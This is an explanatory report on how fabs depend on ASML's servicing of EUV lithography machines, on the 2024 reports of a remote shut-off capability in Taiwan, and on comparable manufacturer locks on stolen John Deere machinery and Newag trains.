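# Lithography machine servicing and remote shut-off as leverage over chip fabs

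## Why chip fabs depend on the makers of their machines

Fabs are factories that make computer chips. Those that make the most advanced chips all rely on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines from one company, ASML, based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands. The machines use EUV light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. They need servicing for as long as they run, including spare parts, visiting engineers, calibration, software updates and technical advice, and most of this comes from ASML.

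That need may give ASML, and any government that can direct it, leverage over fabs that have already paid for their machines. A ban on selling new machines leaves existing ones running, whereas withdrawing service would let them degrade and fail over time. A remote shut-off, meaning a command or withheld authorisation that stops a machine without anyone visiting the fab, would take effect immediately. This matters for AI policy because the same fabs make the chips that train and run AI systems, so a supplier able to stop a fab could in principle set terms for which AI chips the fab makes. Whether that would work depends first on which parts of the machines wear out, how fast, and who can fix them.

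### What happens in a fab

A fab builds chips layer by layer on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, describes the cycle for a single layer. Machines deposit a film of material on the wafer and coat it with photoresist, a substance that reacts to light. A lithography machine then shines light through or off a master copy of the pattern, called the mask, and projects a smaller image of it onto the wafer. The fab bakes and develops the wafer to fix the pattern, etches away unwanted material with reactive gases, sometimes bombards the surface with ions to tune its electrical properties, and strips off the leftover photoresist before starting the next layer. Turning a bare wafer into finished chips takes up to six months and hundreds of steps.

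Different companies dominate different steps of chipmaking. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, and Tokyo Electron of Japan sell deposition and etching machines, the American company KLA sells inspection and measurement machines, and ASML sells lithography machines. The US House Select Committee on the CCP (the Chinese Communist Party) investigated these five equipment makers for eleven months and put their combined share of the world market at 80 to 85%. Fabs rely on all five for maintenance, and the committee concluded that without a continuing relationship a fab could not keep its current production lines commercially competitive. This is a weaker claim than saying the lines would stop, and the difference matters because a fab under political pressure might accept uncompetitive production for quite a while.

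Lithography sets the limit on how small the features of a chip can be. The limit follows a formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how well the optics gather and focus that light, and k₁ is a factor that accounts for everything else the chipmaker does to print smaller features. Shorter wavelengths and larger apertures print finer patterns.

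Immersion machines, the older type, use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). A thin film of water between the lens and the wafer raises the numerical aperture to about 1.35. EUV machines use 13.5 nm light and have a numerical aperture of 0.33 in the standard models and 0.55 in the newest. If k₁ for all three is 0.3, a reasonable value for mass production, the smallest features are about 43 nm for immersion, 12 nm for standard EUV and 7 nm for the newest EUV machines.

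Fabs can get below the 43 nm limit with immersion machines by exposing the same layer several times with slightly different patterns, which is called multipatterning. Chipmakers have pushed this a long way, and it has no sharp physical limit. But each extra exposure needs another mask and more processing steps, and adds a chance of misalignment. EUV can often pattern the same layer in one exposure. When people in the industry say leading-edge chips need EUV, they mean that nobody can make them in volume without it at a tolerable cost and yield (the share of chips that work).

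Fabs still use the older DUV machines alongside EUV, combining immersion DUV and EUV on the same chip. ASML says its DUV machines print most chip layers. A leading-edge fab therefore depends on ASML for both types. ASML is the world's only maker of EUV machines. Nikon and Canon of Japan also make DUV machines, but ASML holds about 83% of the lithography market as a whole.

ASML's high prices are consistent with that position. ASML (2025) reported revenue for the year of €10.4 billion from 44 standard EUV machines, about €237 million each, and €1.16 billion from four of the newest type, about €289 million each. Immersion machines averaged about €79 million.

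### Inside an EUV machine

Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Making the light is even harder, and most of the maintenance that ASML and its customers discuss publicly concerns the light source.

In the light source, a droplet generator melts tin and fires it across a vacuum chamber in tiny droplets, about 50,000 a second in machines of the early 2020s. The generator wears out quickly. According to WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019), a report on an ASML conference talk, one lasted around 100 hours in 2014 and more than 1,000 hours, or about 42 days of continuous running, in 2019. Refilling the tin also used to take time because engineers had to power the system down first. A visitor to the factory, writing for EUV Litho in 2019, saw a newer design that takes solid tin bars without anyone having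 to depressurise the chamber, and called the droplet generator a major source of downtime up to then. A fab's own technicians might fit a replacement generator, but they can't build one.

A powerful carbon dioxide laser hits each droplet and turns the tin into plasma, a gas so hot that it emits light at 13.5 nm. A catcher on the far side collects the droplets that the laser misses. The German company Trumpf builds the laser, which is closer to ordinary industrial equipment than anything else in the machine. Its amplifiers and optics wear like those of other large lasers, but published lifetimes for this model are hard to find. A fab working alone would be more likely to keep the laser running than the droplet generator, though it would still need the right modules.

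The next part is the collector, a curved mirror 650 mm across that gathers light from the plasma and focuses it into the rest of the machine. The exploding tin slowly dirties the mirror, which makes it less reflective. WikiChip Fuse put the loss of reflectivity at about 0.15% per billion pulses in 2019. Chen's *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE* summarises a later ASML talk in which the loss had fallen to 10% over 200 billion pulses, or 0.05% per billion. At 50,000 pulses a second, 200 billion pulses take 46 days. At the 2019 rate, the collector would have lost the same 10% in about 15 days. ASML's light-source engineers have been working toward collectors that last around a trillion pulses, or about 230 days at that firing rate.

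Swapping a collector used to take as much as a week because engineers had to take apart much of the machine to reach it. By 2019 the job took a little over a day, and ASML made the collector easier to reach in its next model, the NXE:3400C, hoping to cut the time to under eight hours. The labour has become easier, and trained fab staff could plausibly do it. But they would still need the mirror itself, and a fab couldn't replace the company that supplies it. The German firm Carl Zeiss SMT is the sole supplier of ASML's lenses, mirrors, illuminators and collectors, and even ASML can't replace it. The Select Committee on the CCP quotes ASML's warning that if Zeiss ended the relationship, "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business."

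The light bounces from the focus off a series of mirrors onto the mask, which is also a mirror, and then through the projection optics to the wafer. Each mirror absorbs roughly 30% of the light that reaches it, so very little reaches the wafer, and small losses in any mirror add up. These optics are further from the tin than the collector and should last much longer. Published replacement intervals are scarce, but ASML's accounts list optical components among the spare parts it sells for machines already in fabs, so some evidently need replacing.

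The wafer sits on a stage that moves it under the light one exposure at a time. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D* product page gives the largest exposure field as 26 by 33 mm, so covering a 300 mm wafer takes roughly 80 to 100 exposures. The current standard model, the NXE:3800E, processes 220 wafers an hour, or one every 16 seconds. The stage floats on magnetic fields, so it has no bearings to wear out, but wear can affect the cables and hoses that move with it, the sensors that track its position and the surface that clamps the wafer. There is also little public information on how long these parts last. After a repair, someone has to recalibrate the stage to within about a nanometre, which probably takes more of the scarce knowledge than the repair does.

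Vacuum pumps are the most replaceable items on the list. Specialist pump companies make and overhaul them for many industries, so a fab can turn to those companies instead of the lithography machine's maker. Opening the vacuum chamber for any reason still takes time, because the fab must pump it down again and check that the machine prints correctly before returning the machine to production.

ASML states that its machines could not print the fine features of advanced chips without the control software it develops, which uses measurements of finished wafers to correct the settings for later exposures. Temperature shifts as small as a thousandth of a degree can matter. A machine with every part intact can therefore still produce bad wafers if its corrections drift.

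All of these stoppages reduce a machine's availability, the share of time in which it is able to print. In 2019, according to WikiChip Fuse, availability was around 70% for the worst fifth of EUV machines and close to 85% for the best fifth, while DUV machines were at about 95%. Chen's summary puts EUV machines at between 75% and 95% by the middle of 2021. A machine with 70% availability loses 110 days a year, and one with 95% loses 18. These figures are five years old or more, and the machines have very likely improved since, but ASML is also working them harder. Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech* describes a future source that fires at 100,000 droplets a second, about double the rate of 2021. It will produce more debris and need a new system to catch it, and it is still years from sale.

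### Contracts, engineers and money

A new machine comes with a 12-month warranty that covers labour and repair parts other than consumables, after which the fab pays for service. The service contracts listed in ASML's accounts range from full service, to a limited amount of labour, to only the availability or use of parts. Most run for a set period at a fixed price. In some, the price depends on how well the machine performs, which gives ASML a direct stake in uptime. Customers without a suitable contract can buy parts and engineers' hours by purchase order.

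ASML also offers a contract for its light sources, called OnPulse, under which the customer pays by the pulse. ASML counts the pulses from each source and sends a bill every month. This is ordinary metering, much like an airline paying for jet engines by the flying hour, but it lets ASML know how heavily each light source has been used.

Software comes on separate terms, and ASML sells some of it on time-limited licences, together with support that it calls integral to the customer's ability to keep using the software. When such a licence expired, the customer would lose the legal right to use the software even if ASML did nothing to the machine.

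The limited-labour and parts-only agreements make sense only if customers do much of the work themselves, as the big ones do. According to ASML's *Customer support* page, the company runs training centres in the Netherlands and Taiwan where its own engineers and its customers' learn to troubleshoot and maintain the machines. It also holds training sessions at customers' sites and gives them manuals and software tools through an online portal. ASML's *EUV Technical Support Engineer (F&T/Defectivity)* (2025), an advert for a job in Arizona, lists transferring know-how to the customer among the support organisation's duties, along with installation, repair and maintenance. How TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, the largest maker of chips to other companies' designs) splits the work with ASML is private. Since it has so many EUV machines, TSMC presumably handles routine upkeep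 jointly with ASML and calls on ASML's specialists for the hard faults.

ASML's recruitment page *Customer Support* listed more than 10,000 support engineers for more than 5,000 machines in 2024, or about two per machine. Covering one post around the clock takes four or five people, so this is enough only because most machines run without trouble most of the time. ASML keeps spare parts close to its customers and meets more than 99% of requests for parts within 24 hours. Fast delivery matters because, by ASML's own estimate, an idle machine can cost a fab thousands of euros a minute. Even at €1,000 a minute, a day's stoppage would cost €1.44 million.

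In 2025 ASML earned €8.19 billion from service and upgrades to machines already in fabs, a quarter of its €32.7 billion in sales and 26% more than the year before. This work cost ASML about €4.03 billion, so roughly half the revenue was gross profit. ASML (2026) reported another €2.49 billion from this business in the first quarter of 2026 and €2.76 billion in the second, together 29% of sales. At that pace the full year would pass €10 billion. As recently as November 2024, ASML's low scenario for this business in 2030 was €11 billion. Total sales reached a record €11.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and chief executive Christophe Fouquet singled out upgrades as surprisingly strong, according to trend.at's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026).

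These figures overstate how much fabs must spend to keep running, because they combine maintenance with upgrades that make a machine faster, which a fab could skip. ASML also has revenue at risk, since four customers brought in 61% of it in 2025. Each accounted for more than 10%, and the largest for 24%.

ASML tells its investors that customers may do more of the servicing themselves or find other suppliers. This is a real prospect for old machines. Around 95% of the machines ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, many of them with second or third owners. But maintaining old machines has taken considerable work even for ASML. About ten years ago, it set up a programme to keep its PAS 5500, a model from the early 1990s, running until at least 2035, because electronic parts had become obsolete, suppliers had stopped supporting them and experienced engineers were retiring. The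 work has included recovering lost documentation, reverse engineering and redesigning circuit boards. An outsider would find it much harder to service EUV machines, which are far more complex, without drawings, source code or Zeiss mirrors.

### Four ways to withhold support

If ASML stopped supporting a fab, by choice or under orders, it could withhold four things. Losing some of them would affect the fab much sooner than losing others.

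A remote shut-off would be the fastest way to stop a machine, taking minutes or less. According to press reports in 2024, ASML could do this to EUV machines in Taiwan. It would work regardless of the machine's wear or the supply of spare parts.

If ASML withheld parts, a fab would start to suffer at the first failure for which it had no spare, and in a large fab that would come soon. If each of 50 machines needs, every 60 days on average, a part that only ASML can supply, the fab will need one about every 29 hours. Next-day delivery has given fabs little reason to keep large stocks, and the parts in a warehouse near the fab may still belong to ASML. Many spare parts are repaired old ones, and ASML reuses 90% of the parts returned from fabs and from its own factory. A fab that lost its supply of new parts would also lose ASML's repair service.

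Withholding engineers would have a slower and less even effect. The fab's own staff would keep doing the routine work, but they would get stuck on recalibration after a major repair and on rare faults that need someone who has seen the same problem on other machines. A fab with long experience of EUV might go for months before this became serious, while a new one might struggle within days. If the new fab had a full stock of spare parts, the lack of engineers could easily cause problems before the lack of new parts did. Skill is also the only thing on the list that a fab can build up under pressure, by training its own staff and hiring ASML's.

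Withholding software updates would be the slowest to affect a fab, because its machines would keep printing about as well on the software they already have. The fab would miss fixes for faults and improvements in speed, and it would have more trouble introducing new chip designs that need new corrections. It would fall further behind its rivals each year, since the NXE:3800E handles 37% more wafers an hour than the model before it, and ASML upgrades machines already in fabs to its latest specifications. Time-limited licences could bring the effect forward to a known expiry date.

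A government can also order only some of these steps, as the Dutch and US authorities have done with the immersion machines that ASML services in China under export licences.

### How fast machines would drop out: an illustration

The numbers in this example are illustrative, chosen to show the arithmetic. Engineers define availability as

A = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

where MTBF is the mean time between failures and MTTR the mean time to repair. Take a machine that fails every 60 days on average for want of a part only ASML can supply. If ASML delivers the part and the repair takes one day, availability is 60/61, or 98%. If the part takes a month to turn up, availability drops to 60/90, or 67%, a little below the worst fifth of EUV machines in 2019. Delay alone would thus cost the fab a third of its capacity, and ASML would never have formally refused anything.

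Under a full cut-off, failed machines are never repaired, so availability eventually falls to zero. If a working machine is equally likely to fail on any day, the share still running after t days is e^(−t/60). Half have failed after 42 days. After 90 days, about 22% are still running, or 11 machines out of 50.

The 60-day interval is an assumption, but it isn't a wild one: the droplet generators of 2019 lasted a little over 42 days.

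Spare parts slow the decline. If each machine has one spare of its own, it stops at its second failure instead of its first, and the share still running becomes e^(−x)(1 + x), with x = t/60. At 90 days that is 56%. If the fab pools its 50 spares, all 50 machines keep running for about 60 days before the decline begins. In either case, each good part keeps one machine running for 60 days on average, so the fab would need about 300 spares to keep all 50 machines running for a year.

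Fabs can also strip dead machines for parts, which helps when machines fail for different reasons. A machine that stopped because its collector failed may still have a good droplet generator that another machine needs. If every machine dies of the same fault, stripping them doesn't help, because they all lack the same part. Suppose failures divide evenly among three parts, so that each part fails every 180 days on average, and the fab can move parts between machines instantly and without damage. If the fab always assembles as many working machines as it can from the good parts, the decline is three times slower, following e^(−t/180).

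| Share of machines still running after | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spares, no stripping | 61% | 37% | 22% | 5% |
| One spare for each machine | 91% | 74% | 56% | 20% |
| No spares, dead machines stripped (three parts) | 85% | 72% | 61% | 37% |

A fab could also combine the two methods. If it stripped its dead machines for parts and held one spare of each of the three parts for every machine, it would run at nearly full strength for about 180 days before the decline started. That many spares would be expensive, but a fab that expected trouble might still think them worth the price, given what a day's stoppage costs.

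Real machines would do worse than this model in some ways and better in others. The stripping figures are optimistic, because moving parts between machines takes time and each move risks damaging something or upsetting a calibration that only ASML knows how to restore. But some parts, such as the collector, degrade gradually. If the collector kept losing light at the 2021 rate, it would be down by about 19% after 90 days and 39% after 180, and the machine would print more slowly without stopping. Because the collector's wear depends on the number of pulses fired, a fab that ran its machines half the time could make a collector last about twice as long. The fab would also save its working machines for the layers and products that matter most, and move what it could to immersion machines with multipatterning. Output of its most valuable chips could then fall by less than the number of working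 machines.

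## The 2024 reports that EUV machines in Taiwan could be shut off remotely

The idea that someone could stop an EUV machine from another country reached the public on 21 May 2024, the day after Lai Ching-te became president of Taiwan. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) carried a Bloomberg report that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded the island. China claims Taiwan, which makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Most of the later talk of an ASML "kill switch" goes back to this report, and all of its sources for the shut-off were anonymous.

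### What Bloomberg reported

Two unnamed people told Bloomberg that US officials had privately brought up the risk of a Chinese attack with their Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts. Two others said that ASML had met with the Dutch government about the threat and reassured officials that it could disable the machines remotely. The same two people said the Netherlands had simulated a possible invasion to assess the risks better.

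The central claim is therefore two people's account of what a company told a government. The two sources may have been well informed, but Bloomberg reported no demonstration of a remote shut-off and gave almost no detail about how it would work.

The only details are in the fuller text that the Bangkok Post printed. The shut-off applies to EUV machines, of which TSMC is the biggest buyer. These machines need regular servicing and updates, and the sources said ASML could force a shut-off "as part of that". This could mean sending a disabling update, withholding a necessary one, or using the connection through which ASML's engineers diagnose faults. These methods would work very differently in a war. TSMC's immersion machines would presumably keep running, but they would be little help in making leading-edge chips, which need both types.

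The sources also said that EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. Some customers, including TSMC, have joint service contracts under which they do part of the routine maintenance and can access their own machines' systems. ASML says it can't see its customers' proprietary data.

Bloomberg reported in its opening sentence that both ASML and TSMC have ways to disable the machines, but the specifics about a remote shut-off all concern ASML. TSMC has less need for one because its staff are on site.

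ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The Taipei Times (2024) gives the ministry's name as the Ministry for Foreign Trade and Development Cooperation. The White House National Security Council and the US defence and commerce departments didn't answer Bloomberg's emails.

Other outlets added to the story as they retold it. The Bangkok Post's opening changed "ways to disable" the machines to "plans" to do so, which implies that somebody has decided when to act and who gives the order. Data Center Dynamics' *ASML adds remote kill switch to TSMC's EUV machines* made two claims that Bloomberg had not. It said ASML had installed a switch in a machine it had already sold, and it attributed the invasion simulations to ASML instead of the Dutch government.

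### What anyone has confirmed

Wu Cheng-wen, Taiwan's new technology minister, was the only official to address the report on the record, when he answered a lawmaker's question about it two days later. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024) quotes him as saying that "it can be done" with today's chipmaking technology, and that the same is true of any machinery "if it is linked online". Wu was describing what is possible with networked machines in general, and he didn't claim to know how TSMC's EUV machines are connected or what ASML had told the Dutch.

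ASML itself declined to discuss a kill switch with The Register, a technology news site, and confirmed only that its machines need a lot of maintenance, like most machinery in a fab. TNW's *Chip wars* (2024), which also got no comment from ASML, called it "not unlikely" that the machines' millions of lines of code included a kill switch, but said it was uncertain whether ASML could really stop the machines.

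TSMC doesn't appear to have said anything about the shut-off since, and no Dutch minister seems to have answered a question in parliament about it. A minister asked now would probably give a short reply. When a member of parliament asked about a separate ASML matter in 2026, the trade minister refused to discuss the government's contacts with individual companies in public.

Nobody has publicly reported a test or use of the shut-off. ASML could have tested it privately on a machine in Veldhoven. That would show that the software works, but it would be much weaker evidence that a command can reach dozens of machines inside another company's fabs during an invasion.

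### What a shut-off would need

A maker can shut off a machine remotely by sending it a command over a network, or by building it to run only with a valid authorisation and then not renewing it.

A remote shut-off command has to travel from ASML through the fab's network to the machine. The machine then has to check that the command is genuine, normally by verifying a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The control software then has to block an essential function, such as firing the laser or moving the wafer stage. The block has to survive a restart and any attempt to reinstall older software from a backup, or the fab's technicians could undo it.

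The software side of the reported shut-off is plausible. TNW quotes ASML's website as saying that embedded software "steers and controls" all of its lithography systems, and a company that writes such software can program it to stop under a given condition.

The network connection needed for a remote shut-off is harder to get, because fabs have good reasons to keep their machines off outside networks. The settings for each production step are among a chipmaker's most valuable secrets. Many fab machines also run old operating systems, which are easy to infect. Fabs keep them because any update may change how a machine behaves and force the fab to check its output again. In August 2018, a variant of the WannaCry malware that nobody had aimed at TSMC spread through the company's fabs after a mistake in installing software on a new machine. TSMC first estimated the damage at about 3% of that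 quarter's revenue.

Fabs therefore put firewalls between their machines and the outside world. They can also use a data diode, a gateway whose hardware lets traffic through in only one direction. ASML could then receive readings from a machine continuously but could not send anything back. TSMC keeps the setup of its own connections private.

EUV machines evidently have some sort of connection to ASML. TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) quotes a document in which ASML told officials in Washington that it can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" across its EUV machines. ASML also bills some customers by the pulse, so data about the light sources must leave the fab somehow. But this doesn't necessarily mean that ASML can control the machines remotely. In the passages TechSpot quotes,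 ASML mentions detecting problems but not disabling machines, even though it was trying to persuade US officials that no one could run one in secret. ASML may have left out a shut-off capability to avoid alarming its customers, or because it doesn't have one.

An authorisation that expired unless renewed would work without a remote connection. An engineer could renew it on a routine visit, and an invader who cut every cable to the fab would only prevent its renewal. But a healthy machine would stop whenever a renewal went wrong, including in peacetime. A fab that loses thousands of euros for each minute a machine stands idle would resist this, or at least insist on a long grace period. There is no public evidence that EUV machines contain such a timer. ASML's time-limited software licences don't prove that they do, since a program might keep running after its licence expired.

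### How much a shut-off would add if China seized a fab

An occupied fab would lose ASML's parts and engineers whether or not a remote shut-off exists. A shut-off would stop the machines sooner, and the earlier example can show roughly how much sooner. In that example, each machine fails every 60 days on average for lack of a part that only ASML can supply. Suppose each machine also needs a new authorisation every 30 days, with the renewal dates spread evenly across the fleet. Both figures are invented.

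| What ASML does when the fab falls | Half the machines have stopped after | Average running time left per machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a command that gets through | minutes | almost none |
| Stops renewing 30-day authorisations | 12 days | 13 days |
| Stops supplying parts; the fab has no spares | 42 days | 60 days |
| Stops supplying parts; one spare for each machine | 101 days | 120 days |

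A wafer spends about three months in a leading-edge fab before packaging and testing. If ASML only stopped sending parts and the fab had no spares, only about a fifth of the EUV machines would still be running when wafers started on the first day of an occupation came out. A remote shut-off would also deny the occupier the chips on wafers already part-way through the fab, many of which would need only another month or two.

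This assumes that the rest of the fab keeps working, but Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, argued that it would not. In an interview that CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* aired on 31 July 2022, Liu said that "nobody can control TSMC by force" because an invasion would leave its fabs inoperable. He said a fab depends on a "real-time connection with the outside world", as NBC Bay Area quoted him, for materials, chemicals, spare parts and software for diagnosing faults. Europe, Japan and the United States all supply some of these.

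Bloomberg's 2024 report quoted Liu as hinting that an invader would find the machines out of order, and dated the interview to September. Liu's full answer is about supply chains and doesn't hint at a switch. His claim would hold even if ASML had no way to interfere with the machines. As TSMC's chairman, Liu also had good reason to say that seizing the company would be pointless. Zakaria had just asked whether TSMC's importance made Taiwan a more tempting target, and Liu went on to say that the economic turmoil from an interruption would make people "think twice".

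The argument still seems right over months. Photoresist for EUV comes mostly from Japanese companies and doesn't keep indefinitely, and a fab uses large amounts of specialised gases and chemicals that it can't make. The argument is less convincing over days or weeks, because fabs hold stocks. An occupier might get useful output before the stocks ran down by persuading or forcing TSMC's engineers to stay, as they already do some of the maintenance and are familiar with the machines' systems.

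A remote command could close that gap only if ASML sent it in time. Taiwan relies on a small number of undersea cables for international traffic, and China could cut them early in an attack. ASML, or whoever instructs it, would therefore have to decide while the situation was still unclear. On the day Wu spoke to parliament, China was stepping up military exercises around Taiwan, and a TSMC executive said the company made 99% of the world's AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI systems. Stopping those fabs over what turned out to be only an exercise would be an enormous mistake, but if ASML waited until troops reached them, the command might never arrive.

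TSMC's own staff wouldn't have the cable problem, because they could disable the machines by hand. They would also be better placed than anyone in Veldhoven to judge whether the fab was about to be captured. But they would be taking some personal risk, since an invading army would be on its way.

A software shut-off would leave the hardware intact, whoever sent the command. That would be useful if the invasion failed, because ASML could turn the machines back on. But if the invasion succeeded, Chinese engineers could take dozens of EUV machines apart at leisure. A stopped machine might be worth almost as much to China as a running one, because China is trying to build its own.

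### A target for attackers

If ASML can stop TSMC's machines remotely in a war, anyone who steals that ability can use it in peacetime. A thief would need ASML's signing key and a way to reach the machines, or an accomplice who has both. ASML counts 314 EUV machines in use worldwide, according to TechSpot. At a deliberately low estimate of €1,000 a minute each, stopping them all for a day would cost about €450 million. That excludes losses to customers waiting for chips and further downtime for any machines that need recalibrating.

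If the machines relied on expiring authorisations, an attacker could shut them down by blocking the renewals, without stealing anything. China could do this to Taiwan without landing soldiers, by cutting cables and keeping engineers off the island. It would then be using a safeguard against invasion as a weapon in a blockade.

The added danger from a built-in remote shut-off depends on what the fab already accepts from ASML. If ASML can install software remotely, an attacker who hacked ASML could already break the machines with a bad update, and a dedicated stop command would add only slightly to the risk. If TSMC's own engineers carry each update into the fab and try it on one machine first, a live command channel would create a new way past defenses that the company has spent years building. The 2018 infection gives TSMC a strong motive to have its own engineers bring in and test updates.

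It would help if ASML required two or three people in different places to approve a command, or if the machine sounded an alarm and waited a day before carrying it out. The delay would stop many thieves, since the fab could call ASML and have the command cancelled, but it would also give an occupying army time to unplug the machine.

### Whether ASML knows where its machines are

A shut-off is useful only against machines that the maker can identify and reach. A dispute with Washington in June 2026 tested ASML's knowledge of its own machines. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's leaders in a series of meetings that the US government believed an EUV machine could be operating in China, although exporting one there has never been legal.

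ASML told Reuters that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any "component, module or equipment specially designed to be used in an EUV machine" (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). Senior US officials, speaking anonymously, accused the company of bad faith and said it had exported equipment related to EUV, including specialised gear for transporting the machines. They declined to show any evidence because the information was sensitive. The commerce department didn't answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof.

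After a meeting with Lutnick in April, ASML prepared the document that TechSpot quotes, titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China". It lists 314 machines in use and 26 that customers have retired, none of them in China. It states that customers "cannot remove, transport, or relocate EUV systems without ASML involvement". The one EUV machine that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC bought is still in the Netherlands, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*.

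This is persuasive for complete, working machines, even though nearly all of it comes from ASML. Each machine weighs about 180 tonnes, has around 100,000 components and takes several aircraft to transport. There are so few machines that a handful of people could visit and check every one. A machine that left its fab would also stop reporting, and it would need parts within weeks. The journalist Howard Liu (2026) reported in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that industry observers greeted Lutnick's concern with scepticism and some ridicule.

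ASML's account is weaker for the 26 retired machines, because a machine that is switched off sends no data. ASML would have to rely on paperwork and inspections, and it hasn't published either. Individual parts are even harder to track. The company's denial covers parts "specially designed" for EUV machines, but the US officials were complaining partly about transport equipment. The two sides could honestly disagree about whether a transport frame fits that description.

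A count of ASML's machines also couldn't reveal one that ASML didn't build. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in China. If US intelligence had detected signs of EUV light in a Chinese laboratory, Lutnick and ASML could both have been telling the truth. This is speculation, but it fits the public facts at least as well as the explanation that a machine was smuggled.

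*Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2026), an internal briefing note for the Dutch trade minister, called the content of Bloomberg's article "geruchten", or rumours. A week later the minister gave parliament a more careful reply in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Sjoerdsma, 2026), writing that the authorities act when they have grounds for enforcement and that they had none at present. The minister wouldn't say whether the United States had shared any evidence, but agreed that unproven allegations should not steer Dutch export controls. The Dutch authorities therefore had no case against ASML in July 2026, but they had not established that nothing had happened.

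ASML's claim to know where every machine is covers only EUV machines. Older machines are much harder to track because there are thousands of them and many have changed hands. In September 2024, two Dutch members of parliament asked ministers about a report that Russia was making chips for weapons on old ASML machines (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van de leden Van der Burg en Kamminga*, 2024).

If Taiwan were invaded, ASML would know where the machines were. Its monitoring would show, perhaps within seconds, that they had disconnected from the network, but an earthquake or a severed cable would produce the same signal. By then ASML could no longer send the machines a command.

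## Remote and automatic locks on tractors, trains and machine tools

Nobody has publicly reported using a shut-off on an EUV machine, so the best evidence on how such a lock works in practice comes from other machinery. Makers have locked farm vehicles, trains and metal-cutting machines, either by sending a command or by programming the machine to stop by itself. The people holding the machines usually had strong reasons to get them running again, and some succeeded.

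### Farm machines taken from Melitopol

In the spring of 2022, Russian troops emptied a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, an occupied city in southern Ukraine, taking 27 machines worth almost $5 million. These included combine harvesters that DW valued at $300,000 each. According to CNN's *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, the troops shipped the equipment more than 700 miles to Chechnya, then found that someone had locked it remotely. The machines' GPS showed that they had ended up in the village of Zakhan Yurt, near Grozny.

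Everything known about the lock comes from one Ukrainian businessman, whom CNN didn't name. Farm Equipment (2022), a trade magazine, credited the shutdown to Agrotek, the dealer whose machines were stolen, as did The Washington Times (2022). But The Drive, a motoring site, noted that the reports never identified who had done it. If a dealer with eight shops could lock the machines remotely, many people outside Deere's headquarters could too. That would have helped in Melitopol, where the dealer knew at once what had happened, but it would also give a thief more places to steal that access from.

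Deciding to lock the machines must have been easy, because they were plainly stolen and no legitimate customer was using them. ASML would find it much harder to decide whether to lock machines in a working fab in Taiwan.

The machines were still locked when CNN published its report in early May, a few weeks after the theft. There is no good public account of what happened to them later. Someone could still sell a locked combine's engine and other parts, and mechanics with enough time might get the combine running. The Melitopol theft is decent evidence that a remote lock can keep thieves from using stolen machines, but it isn't enough to judge whether a lock would hold for a year.

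Locking stolen machines probably didn't harm Deere's reputation. Its legal trouble over software involves paying customers. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission sued the company, alleging that it let only its own dealers have the software needed for many repairs.

### Trains that stopped in Polish workshops

Newag, a Polish manufacturer, sold eleven Impuls trains to Lower Silesian Railways, a regional operator. The trains needed major maintenance after a million kilometres. London Reconnections recounts that SPS, an independent workshop, won the tender for that maintenance and finished work on the first train in spring 2022, but the train wouldn't move.

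Other trains soon stopped too. RAILTARGET reports that when SPS tried to tow a disabled train with a working one, the working train stopped as well. Another Impuls stopped in similar circumstances at a workshop in Szczecin. With more than half of the trains out of service, the railway had to change its timetable and find replacements. Newag attributed the stoppages to a "safety system", which did not appear in 20,000 pages of documentation.

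SPS was paying a contractual penalty of several thousand złoty a day, so it hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers. They analysed the software in the trains' controllers and found what they called deliberate locks. Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts To Make Train Repairs* describes one lock that activated when GPS readings showed that a train had spent time at an independent workshop, and another that activated when someone replaced certain parts without a Newag-approved serial number. Rollingstock World also reports a lock that activated after a million kilometres, about when the contract for major maintenance came up.

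Dragon Sector got the trains running again. The group said in a statement quoted by Railway Technology that it had left the original software unmodified and that nobody could update that software remotely. If so, Newag could not have sent a stop command, and the locks would have worked on their own, much like an authorisation that expires. A competent maintenance company could not get past them, but specialists with physical access to the trains did.

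Newag denies locking the trains. 404 Media reported that Newag threatened to sue the researchers and demanded that the railway withdraw the repaired trains because they had been "hacked" and might be unsafe. Poland's computer emergency response team judged Dragon Sector's findings credible. In its later copyright suit, Newag acknowledged that the researchers had not installed modified software, which weakened its safety argument.

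According to an article on mjd.id.au (2024), that case began on 28 August 2024, and Newag is claiming almost six million złoty (about €1.4 million) from SPS and the researchers. Newag also accuses them of defamation. SPS has been preparing a counterclaim for an apology and the cost of the downtime, and Poland's antitrust authority and prosecutors have taken up the matter. Neither side appears to have won a judgment yet. The researchers have a reasonable defence under European law, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Top System* in 2021 that a lawful buyer may decompile a program to correct errors that affect how it runs.

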